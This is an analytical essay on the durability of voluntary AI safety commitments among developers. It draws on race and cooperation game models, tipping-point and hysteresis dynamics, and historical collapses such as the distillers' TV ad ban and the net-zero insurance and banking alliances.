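Levenstein and Suslow's cartel durations can't predict how long safety commitments will last, because cartel members earn more by keeping their agreement, and customers pay for it, whereas developers bear much of the cost of a safety commitment themselves. The causes of cartel failure are more relevant. Even if no developer broke a promise, a fast new developer outside the commitment could undermine it, as entrants undermined cartels, or a new kind of model could force developers to renegotiate what their promises require.

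### Early AI race models and the problem of enforcement

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) is an early formal model of an AI race. Each developer decides once how much safety to give up for speed, and wanting to finish first can lead it to sacrifice safety. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Racing to Ruin* that such a model cannot address what firms observe or how they coordinate over time. Developers cannot retaliate because each decides only once. The model can explain why safety is low, but not why a promise would hold for years and then fail.

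*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds many rounds of development and a choice of whether to promise to be safe. An unsafe developer progresses s times as fast as a safe one and saves the cost of precautions, but has a probability p of losing everything in a disaster. If the final prize is much larger than the earnings along the way, two unsafe developers do better than two safe ones when s(1 − p) is greater than 1. When s is 1.5, this requires p to be below one third.

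Developers in the model copy whoever is doing well, which favours unsafe development until the risk reaches 1 − 1/(3s), or 78 per cent in the same example. Between 33 and 78 per cent, everyone would be better off if all were safe, but imitation leads them to be unsafe. Punishing all unsafe developers would help in that range, but below it punishment would suppress risk-taking that benefits the group.

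Han and colleagues model pairs of developers who can agree to act safely. Only a firm that signs the agreement and then breaks it faces a sanction, which slows its progress. Either an outside institution or the firm's partner can impose the sanction, though a partner that does so also slows itself. A firm that refuses to sign can take risks without punishment, but a partner that was willing to sign will then take risks too. This arrangement improved outcomes in every short-race scenario they considered. They stress that it needs enforcement, so their result supports commitments that firms join voluntarily but are punished for breaking.

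Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, examines how long developers wait before launching a model. Models become better and safer with time, but whoever releases first takes more than half of the market. In Qi's main example, the first firm gets 70 per cent, and fear of arriving second leads both firms to release at time 0.38, although 2.64 would be best for society. If the firms can make credible promises to wait, there is an equilibrium in which both release at 2.40, but they return to 0.38 if their promises are not credible.

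A loss of credibility would therefore cut development time by 84 per cent at once. But Qi's proof assumes that a firm cannot release early once it has credibly promised to wait, which is what a voluntary commitment has to achieve. If both firms are waiting until 2.40, either could release slightly earlier and raise its share from 50 to 70 per cent and its profit by about 40 per cent. Something outside the release game has to deter this. Qi suggests punishment in repeated competition, which is easier to sustain if firms are patient and the advantage of being first is small.

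### Racing, pacing and three levels of risk

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026), where two firms can race or keep pace with safety research, Fudenberg and Koh also calculate exactly how much risk each outcome requires. A firm's speed ranges from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. The capability frontier is the higher of the two firms' capabilities. The safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and of institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

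Once the frontier passes the threshold, both firms face a disaster hazard, which is the chance per unit of time of a disaster that would end their profits. The hazard never falls as the gap widens, and it may jump as soon as the frontier crosses the threshold. Pausing doesn't remove the danger immediately, because models already above the threshold stay dangerous until safety research catches up.

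Until a disaster happens, a firm with capability A and a rival with capability B earns profits at the rate

e^(αA − βB).

Here α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress and β how much it loses from its rival's. Since α is larger than β, equal progress raises both firms' profits. The firms discount future profits at rate r.

Under the racing strategy, a firm always develops at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, a firm's speed depends on both firms' positions. When the firms are level with each other and at the safety threshold, both advance at speed g and stay at the threshold. When they are level but below the threshold, they race up to it. When they are level and slightly above it, they pause, but if they are far above it, they race because they would lose too much by waiting. A firm that has fallen behind races to catch up, while the leader decides when to start waiting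 for it.

Which strategies are equilibria depends on the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make a race starting at the safety threshold as damaging as the actual hazard does, which may rise during the race.

| Effective hazard | Range | Range if α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5 | Racing an equilibrium? | Pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Yes | No |
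| Intermediate | From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | 0.5 to 1 | Yes | Yes |
| High | Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | No | Yes |

The lower limit is the extra profit growth that two firms get when both race instead of both pacing. If the hazard is smaller than this, both do better by racing and gain nothing from cooperating. The upper limit is the profit growth a leader gives up by slowing down while its rival keeps racing. If the hazard is larger than this, the leader gains by slowing for a while even if it expects no restraint in return.

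In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the effective hazard is 0.9 and r is 3. If the firms start level on the threshold, pacing forever is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)), or 0.4, for each unit of current profit. Racing forever is worth 1/(r + 0.9 − (α − β)), or about 0.345. Both are equilibria, although racing is worth 14 per cent less to each firm.

At intermediate risk, a shock to beliefs could make both firms race by convincing each that the other will. A shock to payoffs could instead move the limits of the intermediate range. Suppose the hazard above the threshold is a constant 0.9, and a new market raises α from 2 to 3. The lower limit rises from 0.5 to 1, which is above the hazard, so pacing is no longer an equilibrium. The same would happen with α still at 2 if research lowered the firms' estimate of the hazard from 0.9 to 0.4.

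Fudenberg and Koh do not model a jump between the two equilibria. Their α, β and g stay fixed throughout the game, and nothing in the model makes firms switch from expecting pacing to expecting racing. Comparing the equilibria shows where a shock could take the firms, but not how likely or how fast the move would be.

The paper also includes a trigger strategy, in which both firms pace until either visibly departs from the agreed path, then both race forever. This can sustain permanent pacing if the hazard never exceeds the upper limit and pacing is worth at least as much as racing at every later point. The ordinary pacing strategy depends only on the firms' current positions, so they can return to the threshold after a small lapse. The same incentives can therefore support an agreement that ends after one lapse or one that survives small lapses, depending on how the firms expect each other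 to respond.

Faster safety research, greater danger and more patience all favour pacing. But when the hazard rises in proportion to the gap, even safety research almost as fast as the firms' top speed doesn't eliminate the racing equilibrium.

### Hidden progress and the value of monitoring

Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. This result depends on the lag L between developing a capability and deploying it. A firm that secretly starts racing gains a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival notices, and the rival can't recover that lead by racing too.

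If the hazard is low, firms cannot sustain pacing, however short the lag. At intermediate hazards they can sustain it up to a maximum lag, and at high hazards they can sustain it however long the lag is. With the values above and a constant hazard of 0.9, the maximum is about 0.61 units of time, which don't translate into months. The limit is sharp, so secrecy could increase for years without consequence until one more small increase made pacing impossible to sustain.

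Slow detection also makes cooperation harder to sustain in the repeated game. If rivals take k rounds to notice a defection, the defector earns T in each of those rounds, and cooperation requires δᵏ to be at least (T − R)/(T − P). With the original payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, a delay of two rounds raises the required δ from 0.5 to about 0.71, so firms with a δ of 0.6 would no longer keep the promise. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR, working within each company, could shorten the delay by tracking models before their release.

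*Racing to Ruin* (July 2026) models two firms that can each stop development only once, and permanently. The danger comes from pushing the frontier further, so it ends when both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, competition can push the frontier only to a definite limit. If the news takes too long to arrive, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium. In the main example, this happens when the average delay is more than 15 units of time.

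The paper then adds distrust. Each firm thinks its rival may be a type that will never stop, whatever happens. With an average delay of 2 units and the same example values, the outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is willing to stop:

- below about 9 per cent, every equilibrium is a race to disaster
- between about 9 and 17 per cent, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both equilibria
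- above about 17 per cent, the race can still continue for some time, but two firms that are both willing to stop are unlikely to race forever.

These percentages are low because disaster is very likely in the example. A firm that learned something new about a rival's intentions could still move from the highest range to the lowest at once.

Faster detection has two opposing effects on such firms. Stopping first becomes safer, because a willing rival will notice sooner and follow. But a firm also loses less by racing until its rival has demonstrably stopped. If each firm puts the chance that the other is willing to stop at about 8 per cent, both stopping immediately is an equilibrium when the average detection delay is more than about 2.3 units. With a shorter delay, each prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below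 about 0.56 units. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore end an agreement, even though a large improvement would secure it.

### Which models can represent a sudden change

| Model | What firms decide | What they know of rivals | What could cause a sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger strategies | Keep or drop a promise each round | Everything, after each round | A higher temptation, an earlier expected end, or one defection |
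| Green and Porter | How much to produce each period | Only a noisy market price | A misleading signal |
| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | How much safety to give up, once | Delayed observation plays no part | Nothing within the model |
| Han and colleagues | Whether to commit and whether to be safe | Whether a partner has committed and cheated | Little, since strategies spread by imitation |
| Qi | When to release | Promised release dates | A loss of credibility, from outside the model |
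| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | How fast to develop, at every moment | Everything, or deployed models only | A change in expectations or payoffs, from outside the model |
| *Racing to Ruin* | When to stop for good | Whether a rival has stopped, after a delay | A loss of trust or a change in monitoring, from outside the model |

Only Green and Porter's model produces breakdowns by itself, through random events that its firms expect to happen occasionally. The trigger-strategy game, Qi's model and both of Fudenberg and Koh's models have sharp boundaries or more than one equilibrium, but the modeller has to add the shock that sets off a collapse. Han and colleagues' model suits the gradual spread of a practice through a large population better than the reactions of five or six companies to the same news.

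Each cause of collapse would leave different evidence. After a false alarm, an investigation should find that nobody had cheated, and firms that retaliate only for a limited time should return to their promise. After a breakthrough, firms should abandon the promise even though they trust each other's reports, and they should not return to it while the temptation remains high. A belief that the race is ending should appear in the firms' forecasts and investment plans before it affects their testing.

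Verification can prevent false alarms, but even perfect monitoring can't stop two firms with a δ of 0.6 from both defecting when T rises to 9. To keep the promise, they would need a smaller reward for launching first or a larger penalty for breaking the promise.

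## Slow pressure, tipping points and the difficulty of return

Most of these models need a shock to set off a collapse. Slow, steady pressure can also end a commitment abruptly if developers respond to what their rivals are doing now and only some of them reconsider at any time.

Let x be the share of developers that currently keep a promise. As in the assurance game, keeping it is worth 10x − c to a typical developer, where c is the cost. Developers differ, so a few would drop the promise even when this value is positive, and a few would keep it when it is negative. Suppose that if they all reconsidered today, the share keeping the promise would be

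1/(1 + e^(−(10x − c))).

This gives a share of 50 per cent when keeping the promise is worth 0, 88 per cent when it is worth 2 and 12 per cent when it is worth −2. The pattern would arise if costs varied between developers with a standard deviation of about 1.8. Suppose also that a quarter of developers reconsider each month, so x moves a quarter of the way towards the new share.

Researchers have used the same kind of model for other choices that become more attractive as more people make them. *Crises and collective socio-economic phenomena* (Bouchaud, 2012) applies it to solar heating and to trust between banks. *Heterogeneity and Increasing Returns May Drive Socio-Economic Transitions* (Weisbuch, Buskens and Vuong, 2007) applies it to environmentally friendly cars.

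### A steady rise in cost

Compliance settles at a level where the formula gives back the same x. Depending on c, there are one or three such levels.

| Cost c | High stable level | Unstable middle point | Low stable level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.9% | None | None |
| 4 | 99.7% | 33% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 50% | 0.7% |
| 6 | 97.8% | 67% | 0.3% |
| 6.5 | 95.5% | 77% | 0.2% |
| 7 | None | None | 0.1% |

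If the developers start at the high level and c rises slowly from 3 to 6.5, compliance falls by less than five percentage points. It is still about 90 per cent when c reaches 6.8, but just beyond that, at about 89 per cent, the high level disappears and compliance falls to almost nothing.

The fall happens because each loss of compliance causes a further loss. When c is 5, a drop of one percentage point in compliance lowers the share of developers that would keep the promise by only 0.07 points, so the effect dies out. This further drop is 0.4 points when c is 6.5 and 0.9 points when c is 6.8. Once it reaches 1 point, the loss sustains itself. *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems* (Abrams, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) calls this figure the loop gain.

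A small rise in cost can cause a large fall in compliance, but the fall still takes time. If c rose from 6.8 to 7 and stayed there, compliance would drop from 90 to about 83 per cent in the first year and to about 23 per cent by the end of the second. Anyone who looked only at the first year would think that the commitment had survived the increase.

### The fold and the way back

On a graph with cost (c) on the horizontal axis and compliance on the vertical axis, the high level is a nearly flat line that begins to dip as c approaches 6.8. There the curve turns back and runs down and to the left, through the unstable middle points, until c is 3.2. It then turns again and runs to the right along the bottom. Each turn is a fold, a point where a stable level meets an unstable one and both disappear. Krueger, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations*,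 contrast folds, beyond which a system has no nearby state to move to, with "safe" changes, in which it moves smoothly to a new state close to the old one.

After the collapse, bringing the cost back from 7 to 6 would raise compliance only from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent, because a developer that returned would be almost alone. At a cost of 5, keeping the promise was worth +4.9 before the collapse but would be worth about −4.9 after it. Most developers return only when the cost falls below 3.2. This is hysteresis, which means that undoing a collapse takes better conditions than those under which it happened.

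Weisbuch and colleagues find the same gap in a car market. In their example, green cars that dominate the market stay dominant until their price, before any savings from mass production, reaches almost 1.3. Once they lose that position, the same price must fall to almost 0.7 before they can dominate again.

The gap between 3.2 and 6.8 arises even though returning costs a developer nothing extra. If developers had to rehire testers, the cost would probably have to fall even further before they came back. *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems* (2025) classifies the collapse of cooperation as a regime shift and warns that full recovery may sometimes be impossible.

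The alternative to lowering the cost is for enough developers to return together. When c is 4, the middle point is 33 per cent, so a joint return by five of twelve developers would bring back most of the rest. In Bloemink's *Social tipping points waiting for the big push* (2025), the economist Rick van der Ploeg recommends a similar approach for green investment. He wants governments to set expectations and pay generous but temporary subsidies that could end once the new equilibrium sustained itself.

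None of this applies if developers take too little notice of one another. If the benefit of jointly keeping the promise were below 4 instead of 10, or if developers' costs had a standard deviation above about 4.5, the curve would have no folds. Compliance would then fall smoothly as costs rose and recover along the same path.

### How a temporary shock can do permanent damage

When c is between 3.2 and 6.8, the middle point separates recovery from collapse. Suppose c is 6 and 97.8 per cent of developers comply. If an accident cut compliance to 70 per cent, compliance would climb back. If the accident cut it to 60 per cent, below the middle point of 67 per cent, compliance would keep falling until almost no developers complied, even though c was still below 6.8.

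A temporary rise in cost can have the same effect. Suppose a rival's product raises c from 6 to 8 and then fails, so that c returns to 6. If the episode lasts five months, compliance falls to 76 per cent and then recovers. If it lasts seven months, compliance falls to 56 per cent and keeps falling after c has returned to 6. The worst losses then come when c is back to normal, so an investigator who looked for a cause only in that period would find nothing unusual.

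The same shock does more harm after a period of slow pressure. At a cost of 4, compliance recovers unless it falls below 33 per cent, but at 6.5 the threshold is 77 per cent. The high level of compliance is only about four percentage points lower at 6.5 than at 4, so almost none of the lost safety margin is visible in the record of compliance.

### Why 6.8 and 3.2 instead of 5

In the global game, which has the same payoffs, developers switch when the cost c reaches 5, whether it is rising or falling. This is because a developer at the switching point expects, on average, half of its rivals to stay.

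Developers in the gradual model expect rivals to keep behaving as they do now. When the cost c is 6 and nearly everyone complies, keeping the promise is worth 3.8, so few developers leave. At the same cost, keeping it is worth about −6 once nearly everyone has left. Because developers base their expectations on past behaviour, a commitment survives longer as costs rise but is harder to restore after it collapses.

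If the cost rises to 7 and then falls to 4, forward-looking developers would return, while developers in the gradual model would stay away. Real developers probably combine both kinds of behaviour.

The number 5 also matters in the gradual model. If each developer chooses partly at random, a run of chance departures can carry the group past the middle point. Bouchaud shows that, over a long enough time, such a group is far more likely to be in one state than the other unless the two are exactly balanced, which here happens at 5. Above 5, the group eventually ends up at the low level, though this can take an extremely long time.

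Chance would end a small group's commitment much sooner than a large group's. In Bouchaud's equations, random variation shrinks with the square root of the number of participants, so it is about nine times as large for twelve developers as for a thousand. Suppose each of twelve developers reconsiders every four months on average, then keeps the promise with the probability given by the formula. Chance alone would end the commitment after about fifty years on average if c were 6, but after about ten if c were 6.5. If the cost rises slowly, the twelve developers' commitment is therefore unlikely to last until c reaches 6.8.

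### When those who stop punishing also start to violate

So far nobody has punished a developer for leaving. Kułakowski and Dydejczyk (2008), in *The norm game*, simulate a norm that depends on punishment. Each player in a network has a boldness, which is its chance of breaking the norm when tempted, and a vengeance, which is its chance of punishing a neighbour that does. The simulation repeats these steps:

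1. It picks a player at random and tempts it. A player that breaks the norm becomes fully bold and will not punish anyone. A player that resists becomes fully committed to punishing.
2. If the player broke the norm, its neighbours decide in turn whether to punish it. A neighbour that does not punish becomes a violator too.
3. The first neighbour to punish reduces the offender's boldness, but pays a cost that makes it less willing to punish again. The remaining neighbours do not have to decide.

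The outcome depended sharply on how bold the players were at the start. In one network, the norm survived if initial boldness was below about 53 per cent, and nearly everyone broke it if boldness was higher. Harsher punishment raised this threshold, and making punishment more burdensome for the punisher lowered it. The sharp threshold appeared only when a player that failed to punish became a violator automatically.

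Having more potential punishers weakened the norm, which surprised Kułakowski and Dydejczyk. This may be because more witnesses can decline to punish before one acts, and each witness who declines becomes a new violator. Suppose each witness has a 20 per cent chance of punishing. With two witnesses, the chance that someone punishes is 36 per cent, and the violation creates 1.4 new violators on average. With ten witnesses, those figures rise to 89 per cent and 3.6.

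AI developers can punish a rival by criticising it publicly or refusing to share research with it. If Birch cuts its testing and Alder says nothing, Alder will find it harder to defend the promise when its own launch is late. But Alder could stay silent and keep testing for sixty days, in which case the rule that silent witnesses become violators would be wrong.

Kułakowski and Dydejczyk recognise this problem. They compare their model with four abrupt changes in national statistics, including a jump in recorded crime in Northern Ireland around the 1997 ceasefire, and accept that the rule clearly fits only two of them. Even a jump that fits is weak evidence for this mechanism, since many others could produce it. Kułakowski and Dydejczyk suggest measuring a norm by how many people punish violations rather than how many obey it. For developers, that would mean counting the firms that still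 object when a rival breaks a commitment, a number that could fall well before any of them shortened a test.

Punishment can also make a norm hard to restore. The review *Network resilience* (2020) describes models in which people who share a natural resource ostracise those who take too much, and these models show hysteresis.

### Early warning signals

As a group approaches a fold, it should recover from small disturbances more and more slowly, which is called critical slowing down. *Detecting the Collapse of Cooperation in Evolving Networks* (2016) lists slower recovery, rising variance and rising autocorrelation (the similarity between one measurement and the next) as signs of it. These signs follow from the mathematics of the fold, so in principle an observer could use them without knowing c or any developer's payoffs.

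In the gradual model, the time that compliance takes to make up half of a small loss is about:

- two and a half months when c is 4
- three months when c is 6
- four and a half months when c is 6.5
- almost two years when c is 6.8.

Over the same range, the correlation between one month's compliance and the next rises from 0.76 to 0.97. If random disturbances stay the same size, the variance of compliance becomes about seven times as large. Most of these changes come very late in the range, between 6.5 and 6.8.

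Early-warning signals have worked in lake experiments. Krueger and colleagues describe one in which researchers altered a whole lake's food web and detected warnings more than a year before the shift was complete. In another, researchers stopped adding nutrients when the indicators crossed set limits, and a developing algal bloom reversed. Results were less consistent for five well-documented shifts in natural lakes, where indicators often appeared, sometimes years ahead, but agreed poorly with one another.

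Slowing down also warns of only some collapses. Abrams and colleagues note that it does not precede collapses caused by random fluctuations or by conditions that change too fast for a system to keep up. *Early warning signals* (2013) cites studies in which shifts came without warning, the signals preceded harmless changes, or ordinary levels of ecological noise made the indicators fail.

Even when a collapse does give warning, AI developers could not supply enough data to detect it. As the cost c rises from 4 to 6.5, the correlation rises from 0.76 to 0.86. By the usual formula for sampling error, distinguishing these two values takes about 250 monthly measurements at each cost. That is more than forty years of data, and the cost would have to stay constant for more than twenty years at each level. A dozen developers that each revise a policy three times a year produce only 36 revisions a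 year, and these record changes in text, not conduct.

The small number of firms makes this worse. One departure among twelve changes compliance by eight percentage points, while the total decline before the fold is only about eleven points. An observer couldn't tell whether a firm had left for private reasons or because a collapse was near. Tracking how firms recover from individual lapses is more practical. If developers that miss a testing deadline take longer each year to return to the agreed schedule, that is direct evidence of slower recovery, although a few cases would prove little.

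### Whether societies have tipping points at all

Some researchers doubt that these ideas should be applied to societies. Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025), in *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, argue that the term now covers so many things, from ocean currents to food waste, that it explains little. The word "point" suggests a precision that nobody has. They add that large social changes that look abrupt often have roots going back decades, and that blaming the final event hides the earlier causes. Calling a change a tipping point can also make it seem inevitable while people are still fighting over it.

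The evidence for social tipping is thin. Manjana Milkoreit, a social scientist at the University of Oslo, told Bloemink that there were no clear examples involving norms, and finding one would require long-run social data that nobody would pay to collect. Milkoreit also pointed out that institutions tend to dampen change, so societies may be harder to tip than ecosystems. Even the original example, white residents leaving American neighbourhoods once enough black residents had moved in, is disputed. Krueger and colleagues report that early studies found no universal threshold, and later ones found thresholds that varied between cities and depended on racial attitudes.

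Abrams and colleagues, who include Milkoreit, reply with a stricter definition. They count a change as tipping only if it has self-reinforcing feedback, a threshold at which small changes have large effects, and persistence, meaning the old state does not return by itself. They exclude the spread of smartphones, for example, because it had no sharp threshold. They accept that a threshold usually depends on several conditions at once. In the gradual model, the critical cost of 6.8 would change if customers began to reward testing or developers became more alike. Abrams and colleagues consider thresholds weakest in social systems, because people can see them coming and act.

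This answers the objection about vagueness better than the one about missing evidence. Abrams and colleagues classify the adoption of electric cars as tipping and cite its S-shaped growth as the sign of a threshold. But ordinary imitation, in which each buyer persuades a few more, produces the same shape without a threshold.

Safety commitments would have to meet a demanding test to fit this definition. If a dozen developers dropped a promise within weeks, that would show only that the change was abrupt, which a common cause could explain. To show feedback, a researcher would need evidence that some developers dropped the promise because others had. To show persistence, the researcher would need evidence that developers did not resume the promise even after it became as easy to keep as when they were all keeping it.

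## Industry agreements that collapsed and agreements that held

Some voluntary agreements between firms in other industries collapsed within months. The dates members left and the reasons they gave provide some evidence of whether they were reacting to one another.

### Telling imitation from a common cause

An outside event that comes after a firm's exit is unlikely to have caused it, unless the firm saw the event coming. The order in which firms exit is weaker evidence that one exit caused another. If a new law makes a promise risky for every firm, a firm whose board decides slowly will leave after one whose board decides quickly, even if the first exit had no influence on it.

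The reasons firms give for leaving can help, but firms choose them carefully. A firm may say it left because others had left in order to avoid blame for its own decision, while one that did copy its rivals may prefer to attribute its exit to an internal review.

The best way to separate the effect of an outside event from the effect of earlier exits is to compare firms that the event affects to different degrees. Suppose a court ruling makes a promise legally risky for firms that sell in America. Before any exit becomes public, 40 per cent of the firms with American sales leave, and none of the others do. Once those exits are public, a further 20 per cent of each group leave, bringing the totals to 60 and 20 per cent. The ruling explains the first exits. The later ones look like a reaction to them, because firms that the ruling doesn't affect left at the same rate as those it does. In practice,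 firms usually announce their exits straight away, so researchers can rarely observe the two stages separately.

Imitation and a common cause can also combine. If Alder leaves because its lawyers decide that a promise is illegal, Birch may learn of the legal risk from Alder's departure and leave too. Birch would have stayed if Alder had, so this is still a cascade. But persuading Alder to return would not bring Birch back, because Birch would still know about the risk.

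### The distillers' ban on broadcast advertising

American distillers gave up radio advertising in 1936 and extended the ban to television in 1948. A spokeswoman for their trade association said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Furor Brewing Over Seagram Plan for More TV Liquor Ads* that distillers had only recently got their licences back after Prohibition and offered the ban as a concession. No federal law required it, and brewers and winemakers made no such promise.

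The ban became more expensive for distillers as spirits lost customers. The magazine Regulation's *Harmonizing Alcohol Ads* (1998) reports that annual sales fell from about 200 million cases in 1979 to 135 million in 1996. In the autumn of 1995, executives at Seagram, a leading distiller, wrote a 27-page memorandum on how to leave the ban. They decided to start advertising on cable and local stations without a public announcement. They knew broadcasters might refuse the commercials, partly to protect the $626 million a year that brewers spent on television.

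The ban then ended within eight months:

- In March 1996, Seagram advertised its Crown Royal whisky during an equestrian event on cable television.
- In June, it ran the same commercial on a local station in Corpus Christi, Texas, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Other News* (1996).
- Another distiller, Paddington, then asked its agency to approach local stations, and a third, Sidney Frank, soon followed.
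- In October, the Wall Street Journal reported that most members of the trade association, the Distilled Spirits Council of the United States (DISCUS), wanted to end the ban.
- On 7 November, the association's eight-member policy board, which represented about 90 per cent of spirits sales, voted unanimously to end it.

Eight months is less than 2 per cent of the 48 years the television ban had lasted, so this was a collapse in the sense used here.

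Falling sales were a shared cause, but they had put pressure on every distiller for more than fifteen years before Seagram acted. Another possible cause was a Supreme Court ruling of 13 May 1996, which made it harder for governments to restrict truthful advertising. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press says the ruling was part of the reason for the November vote. The ruling can't explain Seagram's exit, since Seagram had written its plan the previous autumn and aired its first commercial in March. Paddington and Sidney Frank could have been reacting to either Seagram or the ruling. Most plausibly, years of falling sales had made the other distillers ready to leave, and Seagram showed them that they could.

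An earlier breach had not had this effect. The Los Angeles Times (1996) reported that Allied Domecq had already been advertising a brandy for five years, but still called Seagram's commercial the first by a major liquor company on an English-language station. Competitors may therefore have paid less attention to Allied Domecq.

Seagram also learned how consumers would react to its exit before committing itself. The Los Angeles Times' *Seagram Plans More TV Ads for Whiskey* reports that the company received about 100 calls from consumers, with mixed opinions, after the Texas commercial. Seagram then added more stations.

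The vote ended the distillers' ban on liquor commercials, but what Americans saw on television changed much more slowly. President Clinton urged the industry to restore the ban. ABC, CBS and Fox refused to carry liquor commercials and NBC advised its stations against them, which replaced much of the restraint the distillers had given up.

The distillers also kept the rest of their advertising code after one of its promises collapsed. A review board hears complaints about advertisements and urges firms to withdraw those that break the code. DISCUS's *Semi Annual Code Report July 2005 December 2005* records that members fully complied with the board's decisions, though this is the association's own account.

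### The Net-Zero Insurance Alliance

Eight large insurers founded the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance in 2021 with support from the United Nations. They promised to bring the greenhouse gas emissions of the activities they insured to net zero by 2050, with removals balancing any emissions that remained. UNEP FI, the UN body that convened them, noted that each company would decide how to get there. By March 2023 the alliance had about thirty members.

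| Date in 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 31 March | Munich Re leaves |
| By 6 April | Zurich leaves |
| 19 April | Hannover Re leaves |
| 15 May | 23 state attorneys general in the US write to the members |
| 22 May | Swiss Re leaves |
| 25 May | AXA and Allianz leave |
| By 26 May | SCOR, QBE and Sompo have left |
| End of July | 11 members remain |

In their letter, the attorneys general questioned whether insurers could legally work together on climate goals (Kentucky Attorney General, 2023). More than a dozen members left in the next three weeks (Rives and Barrett, 2023). By 26 May, six of the eight founders had left, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Allianz, AXA, QBE, Sompo resign* (2023).

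The letter looks like a clear common cause, because it raised the same legal threat for every member at once. AXA's behaviour fits this explanation. It chaired the alliance, and Dyson (2023) reported on 28 April that AXA, Aviva and Generali said they remained committed. AXA left less than four weeks later, after the letter arrived. But Swiss Re, another founder, had also left by then, so AXA could have been reacting to that too.

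The letter can't have caused the first three exits. Munich Re had already cited "material antitrust risks", according to JD Supra, so members were worried about the law before the attorneys general wrote to them. The other members could also see from Munich Re's exit that one of the world's largest reinsurers (companies that insure other insurers) took that risk seriously. In April, Intelligent Insurer's *Another Big 4 reinsurer leaves Net-Zero alliance; sparks fears of further exits* (2023) reported analysts' warnings that the departure of large founders could lead many others to leave. The exits may also have encouraged the attorneys general by showing them that members were willing to leave.

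Differences in members' exposure to American law offer some further evidence. The alliance had no American members (Insurance Journal, 2023), but several members did a lot of business in the United States. Atlas Magazine's *Ten insurers and reinsurers withdraw from the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance* (2023) lists Matmut among those that left. Matmut is a mutual insurer that sells mainly in France, so American law is a weak explanation for its exit. Aviva and Generali faced the same letter as AXA and were still members on 26 May, so the letter wasn't enough to make every founder leave. A proper test would compare exit dates with the share of each member's premiums that came from America.

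In April 2024, the UN replaced the alliance with a forum that had 19 founding members. *Global Insurers' Climate Alliance Relaunches After Member Exodus* (Jessop, 2024) reported that the forum had weaker membership requirements. The insurers had not returned to their old promise, but this isn't good evidence of hysteresis because the legal threat remained.

### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in 2021 with 43 members and had 144 by October 2024. Members had to bring their lending into line with limiting global warming to 1.5°C. Goldman Sachs announced its exit on 6 December 2024, a month after Donald Trump won the US presidential election. The rest of the six largest Wall Street banks had left by early January 2025, and Canada's six largest banks soon followed.

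The alliance then weakened its promise by dropping the 1.5°C requirement, and took on more of a supporting role (Insurance Journal, 2025). Its largest European members still left: HSBC in July 2025, Barclays on 1 August and UBS on 7 August. On 27 August, UNEP FI (2025) announced a vote on replacing the membership organisation with a set of guidelines, and paused the alliance's work. The members voted in favour, and the alliance closed immediately, according to Insurance Journal's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members* (2025).

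A count of members would have understated the Net Zero Banking Alliance's decline. In mid-August 2025 it still had 125 banks, only 13 per cent fewer than at its peak. ESG Today's *Net Zero Banking Alliance Ceases Operations* (2025) puts its members' assets at $74 trillion in 2024, and by August 2025 the total had fallen about 45 per cent, to $41 trillion. The alliance then closed, which ended membership for the banks that had stayed.

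Trump's election is an obvious common cause of the American exits. Republican politicians had threatened members with lawsuits and the loss of state business, and a hostile administration was about to take office. Goldman may have had a different reason. Bloomberg's *Goldman Decides to Leave World’s Top Climate Alliance for Banks* (2024) cites someone familiar with the decision who said new European reporting rules were the main motive. If so, the first exit had its own cause. But the other five banks saw both the election and Goldman's exit within a few weeks, so we can't tell from the dates they left which mattered more.

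The exits in Europe are better evidence of imitation. Barclays said that after most global banks had left, the alliance "no longer has the membership to support our transition" (Argus Media). UBS (2025) said it was leaving "like a number of our global peers", though it also said it had outgrown the alliance's help. European executives had previously cited access to other banks as a reason for staying, and each exit made that access less valuable. Developers that shared a testing laboratory would face the same problem.

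Barclays and UBS also had American business to protect, and blaming the other banks was less awkward than admitting to political pressure. But BNP Paribas, Deutsche Bank and Santander had large American operations too, and none had left by mid-August, eight months after Goldman did. European law already required progress towards net zero, so leaving may have been less useful to them. BNP had questioned the value of membership in June but was reluctant to attract headlines by leaving.

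Share prices provide another test. Hartanto et al. studied 102 listed banks and found that leaving had no significant average effect on the leaver's own share price. But on several exit dates, share prices fell at banks that had stayed. They conclude that investors saw membership as more costly once the alliance had begun to lose credibility. This fits a cascade, but investors could also have read each exit as a sign that political pressure was getting worse. Yildirim and Vanwalleghem found that the founders' shares fell by about 2 per cent when they joined, which suggests that investors initially took the promise seriously. Later signings and exits had no significant effect.

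The banks' promise may have changed their lending very little. Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez (2024) examined European loan records and found that banks with net-zero commitments neither cut credit to the sectors they had targeted nor lent more to renewable energy projects. Their borrowers were also no more likely to reduce emissions. There's little sign that the alliance's collapse changed lending either. Wall Street's financing of fossil fuels fell by 25 per cent in the first seven months of 2025, just after its banks had left the alliance, because the oil market was weak.

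### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

States can also abandon a voluntary promise quickly. From late 1958, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a treaty. President Eisenhower had announced the American promise on the condition that the Soviet Union also refrain from testing.

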